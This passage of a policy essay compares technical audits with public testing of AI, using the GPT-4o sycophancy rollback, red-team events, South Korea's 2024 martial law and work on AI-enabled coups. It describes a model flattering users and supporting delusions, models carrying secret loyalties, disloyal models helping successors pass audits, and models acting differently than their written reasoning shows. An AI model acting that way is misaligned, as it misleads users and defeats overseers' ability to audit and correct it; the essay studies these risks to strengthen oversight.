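OpenAI began the release on Thursday 24 April and completed it the next day. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. Many users soon complained that it praised almost anything they wrote, and VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) reports that it supported delusions and destructive ideas. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and it changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday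 it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

The case supports learning from use because the public exposed the fault and OpenAI corrected it in about five days. But users' reactions had also helped cause the fault and then hide it. People who enjoy flattery are unlikely to report it, so the reporting rate in the A/B test may have been close to zero. The complaints that worked came from people who described what the model had told them, which a developer could not learn from even millions of thumbs-up ratings.

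An earlier audit might also have caught the fault. OpenAI's published rules for its models already discouraged flattery, so an auditor checking the model against them would have had reason to test for it. OpenAI has since added such tests and said it would treat behavioural problems as grounds for blocking a launch.

### Technical audits and public testing compared

| | Technical audit | Public testing |
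|---|---|---|
| Access | Can include logs, training data and versions without safeguards | Usually only the product, with its filters on |
| Skill | High, but few people have it | Mixed; many testers know little about AI but a lot about their own work, language or illness |
| Variety of situations | Limited by the auditors' time and imagination | Wide, though testers often crowd around familiar topics |
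| Independence | Depends on who pays and who controls publication | High when users organise themselves, lower when the developer supplies the system and judges the reports |
| Confidentiality | Contracts can protect trade secrets and dangerous findings | Weak, because findings can spread quickly |
| Legitimacy | Comes from expertise and agreed standards | Comes from the participation of people the system affects |
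| Power to stop a release | Only if a law or contract provides it | None directly, though publicity can lead a company to withdraw a product |

Public testing is most legitimate where people disagree about what counts as harm. McGregor and colleagues found that some outputs, such as certain depictions of religious figures, are taboo or illegal in one culture and celebrated in another. More technical skill would not settle such disagreements. According to the ITPro Today article, Rumman Chowdhury, who helped write the report on the 2023 event, argued that public exercises capture more diverse perspectives than a typical professional team. But visitors to a hacker convention in Las Vegas are not representative of the public either.

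The strongest reason to keep some tests private is that their results need to stay confidential. AI Village planned to publish all the data from its 2024 event. That is helpful when the data shows a model making arithmetic errors, but publishing a reliable way to get help with a biological weapon would put people in danger.

### Trials before release

Most public testing happens after release, because people need access to a system to find faults in it. A developer can do some of it earlier by running a limited trial. HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* describes a week-long trial in which Anthropic invited outside researchers to attack new safeguards on a demonstration version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI planned an "alpha" phase for some updates, in which volunteers would try the model before launch.

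Suppose 10,000 volunteers each have three conversations a day for two weeks, for a total of 420,000. A fault that occurs once in 100,000 conversations would appear about four times. If the volunteers report half the cases they see, the developer has about an 88% chance of hearing about the fault, and about four people will have encountered it instead of 300. But if they report only one case in 100, as in the earlier example, the chance falls to about 4%. A trial of this size is therefore little use unless the volunteers know what to look for and can report it easily.

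Volunteers may also be the wrong people to test for some faults. A flattering chatbot could badly harm someone in a mental health crisis, but people in crisis are unlikely to sign up for a trial. An open trial would be a poor way to test a model without safeguards for information about biological weapons, because it would give that information to strangers. Experts would have to do that test first, in private.

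### Who bears the risk and does the work

One objection is that public testing makes the public bear the risk and do the company's work without pay. In the first example, about 300 people encounter the fault within a month, and none of them agreed to be testers.

A developer could reply that a reasonable audit would probably have missed the fault, so those people would have encountered it anyway. This is a fair answer for rare faults that do little damage, but a poor one when a better check before release would have found the problem, as may have been true of GPT-4o, or when the people harmed are not users.

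Paying testers fairly is difficult. The students in the WeAudit study tried about five sets of prompts for every report they filed, so paying per report would have left much of their work unpaid. If testers were paid for their time instead, they could pretend to be exploring. The 2024 DEF CON event paid out $7,400, or about $15 per participant for two days, and one security engineer won $2,350 of it. Many hackers presumably came for the challenge rather than the money. But a company could be tempted to hold a cheap contest instead of paying at least $300,000 for the most basic audit that Brundage and colleagues describe.

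Users also have little say in what happens to their reports. Some practitioners told Deng and colleagues that they would prioritize findings that surprised other users, partly because those were likely to attract media attention. Deng and colleagues want companies to pay testers fairly and the law to protect people who audit a system from outside. McGregor and colleagues suggest recording flaws in a public database, as the US government does for software vulnerabilities. Users harmed by a flaw could then see whether the company already knew about it at the time.

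## Human refusal as a check, and audits as its replacement

Users put pressure on a company from outside by reporting faults, while government staff and soldiers can check their leaders from inside. A leader who wants to do something illegal usually needs many of them to carry it out, and any of them can refuse, delay or tell someone. If AI systems take over their jobs, this check will weaken. Some researchers therefore want auditors to examine those systems before the state starts to rely on them.

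### South Korea's martial law

President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law at 22:27 on 3 December 2024. He sent troops and police to the National Assembly, which has the constitutional power to demand an end to martial law. Enough lawmakers got in to pass this demand at 01:02 the next morning, and his cabinet lifted the decree within hours. The Constitutional Court, which removed Yoon from office in April 2025, said the vote was possible only because of "public resistance and the passive execution of duties by the military and police", according to the unofficial translation in Korea Pro's *Full text* (2025).

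*The Professional Duty to Resist Unlawful Orders* (Won, 2025) names Colonel Kim Moon-sang, who controlled access to the airspace over Seoul, among the people who resisted. He turned the special forces' helicopters away three times because the troops would not say clearly why they were coming, which delayed them by about 40 minutes. The helicopters reached the Assembly at 23:40, so the troops had 82 minutes before the vote instead of about two hours.

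All seven members of one military command's legal office also opposed an order to seize the election commission's servers. The legal director of the Army's 1st Corps advised that the orders the corps had received were illegal, and the corps sent no troops, although others did. Yoon called Hong Jang-won, deputy head of the intelligence service, directly and told him to help with arrests, but Hong ignored the order.

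Many others obeyed. The Korea Times' *Ex-special forces commander sentenced to 12-year prison term for martial law role* (2026) reports the conviction of Kim Hyun-tae, whom prosecutors accused of leading troops to break the Assembly's windows and cut its power. A lawmaker said soldiers sent to the election commission stalled by eating instant noodles at a nearby shop and left without the servers (The Korea Times, 2024). But the Constitutional Court found that troops at the commission had taken the staff's phones and recorded the computer systems.

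Some people both obeyed and resisted. Lee Sang-hyun, the commander of the 1st Airborne Brigade, kept live ammunition from his troops and told them to avoid civilians, according to The Diplomat's *The Martial Law Crisis* (2025). He later received a ten-year prison sentence for his part in the operation.

Courts and prosecutors have since challenged two of the best-known accounts of refusal. Kwak Jong-keun, who commanded the special forces, said three days afterwards that he had defied a clearly illegal order to drag lawmakers out (Bloomberg, *Special Forces Chief in Seoul Defied Order to Drag Out Lawmakers*, 2024). Lee testified that Kwak had passed the order on (The Asia Business Daily, *Lee Sanghyun, Commander of the 1st Airborne Brigade, Testifies*). The Korea Times (2024) reported that Kwak stopped his troops from entering after field commanders told him they could not proceed. In September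 2026 a court sentenced Kwak to nine years, and the judges thought he had played the leading role in sending special forces to block the vote (최, *'계엄軍 지휘부' 모두 실형...1심 "여인형 18년·이진우 15년*, 2026).

The other case is Colonel Cho Seong-hyun, who received a state medal in 2025 for refusing illegal orders. Herald Business' *Cho Seong-hyeon faces insurrection charges for relaying order to deploy troops* describes evidence that he first told his units to take their batons and remove people from the Assembly. He didn't tell them to stand by at a bridge until around 1 a.m., which was probably too late to affect the vote. Prosecutors indicted him in August 2026, although an earlier special prosecutor had judged his conduct passive or a refusal. Cho's lawyers say that he thought he was in an unannounced drill and that he held his troops back on purpose, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Do Not Cross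 Seogang Bridge*.

Civilians deserve much of the credit too. Thousands blocked military vehicles and helped lawmakers climb the walls, according to Amnesty International's *A 6-hour lesson from Korea* (2025). The defence ministry honoured only 15 service members for refusing or delaying orders. Nobody can say whether their resistance would have been enough without the crowd, but it slowed an operation that had less than three hours to succeed.

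South Korea is also an unusually encouraging case. Davidson and colleagues' *AI-Enabled Coups* (Forethought, 2025) counts more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010. In each, too few people refused, or they refused too late.

### A thousand people and a thousand copies

Suppose an illegal order needs 1,000 people to carry it out, and each independently has a 1% chance of refusing. The chance that at least one refuses is 1 − 0.99<sup>1,000</sup>, or about 99.996%. On average, ten will refuse.

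Now suppose 1,000 copies of one AI model do the work, and the model has a 1% chance of refusing the order. If the copies all behave alike, the average is still ten refusals, but there is a 99% chance that every copy obeys and a 1% chance that every copy refuses. Real copies would differ somewhat, because they would work in different situations and their answers vary at random.

The 99.996% figure overstates how reliable people are. Soldiers watch one another and follow their officers, so their refusals are not independent. If the 1,000 people belong to ten units, and each unit does whatever its commander decides, the chance that anyone refuses falls to about 9.6%.

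One refusal may also not be enough to stop an order. If the leader can manage without 19 of the 1,000 people, the order fails only when at least 20 refuse. If each person independently has a 1% chance of refusing, the chance of that is about 0.3%. If each person's chance rises to 3%, the order fails about 98% of the time. A modest change in people's willingness to refuse can therefore decide the result, and a lawyer's advice or a crowd outside the building could cause it.

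In principle, copies of a model could be a better check than people. If a model refused 99% of illegal orders, 1,000 copies of it would usually all refuse together, which no army could match. But a leader with private access could keep rewording an order until one copy accepted it, then send that version to every copy. A colonel who received hundreds of versions of an illegal order would remember the earlier ones and might report them. Davidson and colleagues warn that leaders could also use AI to write justifications that would persuade military systems.

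Identical copies could also make the opposite mistake. If the model wrongly judged a lawful order to be illegal, every copy might refuse it, perhaps during an invasion.

### Hidden loyalties

Davidson and colleagues argue that democracies rarely suffer military coups because soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too. Replacing soldiers and officials with AI could remove this protection in two ways.

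The systems might openly obey one person. In one of the report's scenarios, a country under threat from a rival rushes to buy robots to replace soldiers. The developer trains them to follow both the law and the head of state, but nobody specifies which comes first when the two conflict. As a result, the robots carry out some illegal orders.

A system might also have a secret loyalty, appearing to serve an institution while working for someone else. The head of an AI company could tell obedient AI engineers to build this loyalty into the next model. That model could pass it on to its successors, and an army might eventually buy one of them.

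These scenarios depend on AI that surpasses the best human experts and can control robots good enough to replace soldiers. In April 2025, Davidson and colleagues thought it would still be very difficult to hide a loyalty in a prominent model. They expected this to become easier as AI systems take over AI research, because fewer people will see how developers make each model.

The report recommends "alignment audits", which investigate whether a model has hidden objectives. Auditors would need access to the model's internals and training data, and ideally to the training code, its change history and the relevant logs. Someone inserting a hidden loyalty may have to use unusual techniques, which auditors could spot more easily in the code than in the finished model's behaviour. If a company will not give outsiders this much access, the report suggests an audit with full access by an internal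 team and a more limited audit by outsiders.

Auditing a system only when the army buys it could be too late. If the developer's internal models are already disloyal, they could put a lot of effort into helping a new model pass the army's tests. The developer may also have much better AI than the auditors do. This is a reason to audit from training onward rather than rely on a single check before delivery. The report also recommends that armies buy from several independent developers, so that one hidden loyalty would not affect every system.

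Forethought's 2026 post *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* covers government use of AI after deployment. It cites South Korea as an example of a check that could disappear if nobody is left to refuse an order or carry it out slowly. Developers cannot easily watch for abuse because government contracts often forbid them to keep any data. Legislatures often lack the access and expertise to do it themselves.

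The post therefore proposes that the US government log its use of AI comprehensively and keep the logs as federal records. Software would flag suspicious behaviour to an oversight body, such as a congressional committee or a court that handles secret intelligence cases. The Government Accountability Office would get more capacity to audit national security uses. These checks would operate after deployment, but Congress would have to create them beforehand, or the first months of use would have no records.

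### Law-following AI

Auditors who look for disloyalty also need to know what a loyal system should do when its superior gives an illegal order. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes designing AI agents to obey human laws, and focuses on agents that can do computer-based work as competently as human experts. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (Hernandez Delgado, 2025) explains that obeying the law would rank above an agent's other design objectives. The agent would have legal duties but not the full rights of a legal person.

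*AI Agents Must Follow the Law* (O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes verifying that AI agents will obey the law, even when instructed not to, before they receive any government power. An auditor would have to go beyond testing ordinary behaviour and give the agent illegal orders, including some that come from the right person and cite a plausible legal authority. The auditor would also have to test the agent in the same configuration the government would use.

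One reason to build obedience to law into an AI agent is that punishment may not work on it. South Korean officers who receive an illegal order in future will know that courts sent their predecessors to prison. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) argues that similar threats may not deter AI agents, whose motives may be very different from people's, but that an agent designed to accept the law as a reason for action would comply even without sanctions.

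Legal requirements are harder to determine in a crisis. Yoon claimed that martial law was legal, and the Constitutional Court took four months to rule that it was not. An AI system guarding the Assembly would have had to decide that night. Judges may disagree even with plenty of time. The Korea Herald's *Yoon Suk Yeol's sentence rises to 7 years in prison on appeal* reports that a lower court acquitted Yoon over false press guidance he had ordered an aide to write, reasoning that aides had to follow such an instruction. The appeal court convicted him, saying officials do not have to follow unlawful or unjust instructions.

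Forethought's post lists other open questions, including which laws an agent should follow and how it should judge whether an action is likely to break them. More than forty scholars discussed the idea at a workshop in August 2025, but LawAI's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026) does not claim that they reached a consensus. A narrower rule would be easier to test. For example, a system could refuse to help anyone stop a legislature from meeting, whatever legal argument came with the order.

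Even an AI system that always obeyed the law would not replace everything that people did in Seoul. Colonel Kim turned the helicopters away because no one would tell him their purpose, and he did not first have to decide whether martial law was constitutional. The soldiers at the noodle shop wasted time. A government could require AI systems to demand a stated purpose for unusual orders, but it is unlikely to buy a system that wastes time as those soldiers did.

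### Why the order matters

Auditors can examine an AI system's training and test it thousands of times, which nobody can do with a soldier. But, as with any audit, a later update could make their findings out of date. The government they are meant to restrain may also control the expertise and access they need, and it could classify their report or replace them with friendlier auditors. Auditor independence is harder to secure when the client commands an army. The public also cannot test a secret military system for itself.

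Colonel Kim did not need permission to refuse, whereas an auditor has to apply for access. He was also responding to a real order on the night itself, which an auditor working months earlier could only have imagined. But refusal is much less dependable than an audit, because people obey out of fear, because they do not know what an order is for, or because everyone else is obeying.

For most AI products, a late audit can still help because the developer can correct or withdraw the product, as Anthropic did with Fable 5. But a government that has dismissed its soldiers and officials cannot quickly restore the check that their ability to refuse orders provided. Recruiting and training new people could take years, and the leader they might restrain could block the funding. Strikes would also achieve little if AI systems were doing the strikers' work.

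Suppose an army replaced most of its soldiers with robots, and auditors then discovered that the robots were secretly loyal to some person or group. The auditors could report this to the legislature or the courts, but whoever controlled the robots might already be strong enough to ignore both. So someone who supports staged release for chatbots could still want audits before deployment when the state replaces people who can refuse orders.

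Staged deployment is possible here too, as long as the existing staff stay. A government could run AI systems beside them and let auditors study the results before it cuts any jobs. This would cost more, since the government would pay for both, but it would keep human refusal as a check while the audits were unproven.

### Records, security and partial automation

Supporters of faster adoption can point out, as Forethought's post itself does, that AI systems leave better records than people do. They write out much of their reasoning and create records automatically, and other AI systems can search those records for suspicious behaviour. In South Korea, by contrast, prosecutors are still arguing nearly two years later about what Colonel Cho meant.

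This helps investigators, but a record can stop something only if someone reads it in time and can act. Yoon's troops were trying to shut down the legislature, one of the institutions that would receive the alerts. The tests of frontier models also showed that models can behave differently without any sign of it in their written reasoning. Good records are therefore a reason to combine audits with live monitoring that several institutions can see, so that no single leader can switch it off.

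Forethought acknowledges that slow adoption also creates security risks. A democracy that checks its AI for years while a hostile state deploys its own may lose a war, and its safeguards would then protect nobody. The post therefore favours safeguards that do not significantly reduce military capability or delay adoption. Its suggestions for autonomous weapons include limiting how much force one person can command, requiring several people to authorise certain actions, and restricting where the weapons can operate.

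The security argument is strongest for weapons used against a foreign enemy. It is much weaker for domestic policing, surveillance or an election commission, where a few months' delay would rarely help a rival state. A government could reasonably deploy a missile defence system after a short audit but require a long one for a system that decides whom the police arrest.

The most reassuring reply for now is that automation is only partial. Militaries already use AI, and Forethought's post mentions reports that Claude helped with targeting during US operations against Iran, but people still fill the ranks, so a leader needs their cooperation. This protection weakens as their number falls. In the example above, if only 100 of the 1,000 people remain, the chance that at least one refuses is about 63%, and with ten it is under 10%. The leader may also choose who stays.

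A coup does not require a fully automated army. Davidson and colleagues note that a few battalions have been enough when they could keep other forces from intervening. Which jobs people keep may therefore matter more than how many. Colonel Kim was able to delay the helicopters by himself because they needed his approval, and one legal director helped keep a corps in its barracks. A government that automated most of its army but left people in posts like these would preserve more of the check that human refusal provides than one that kept thousands of soldiers but automated the approvals.
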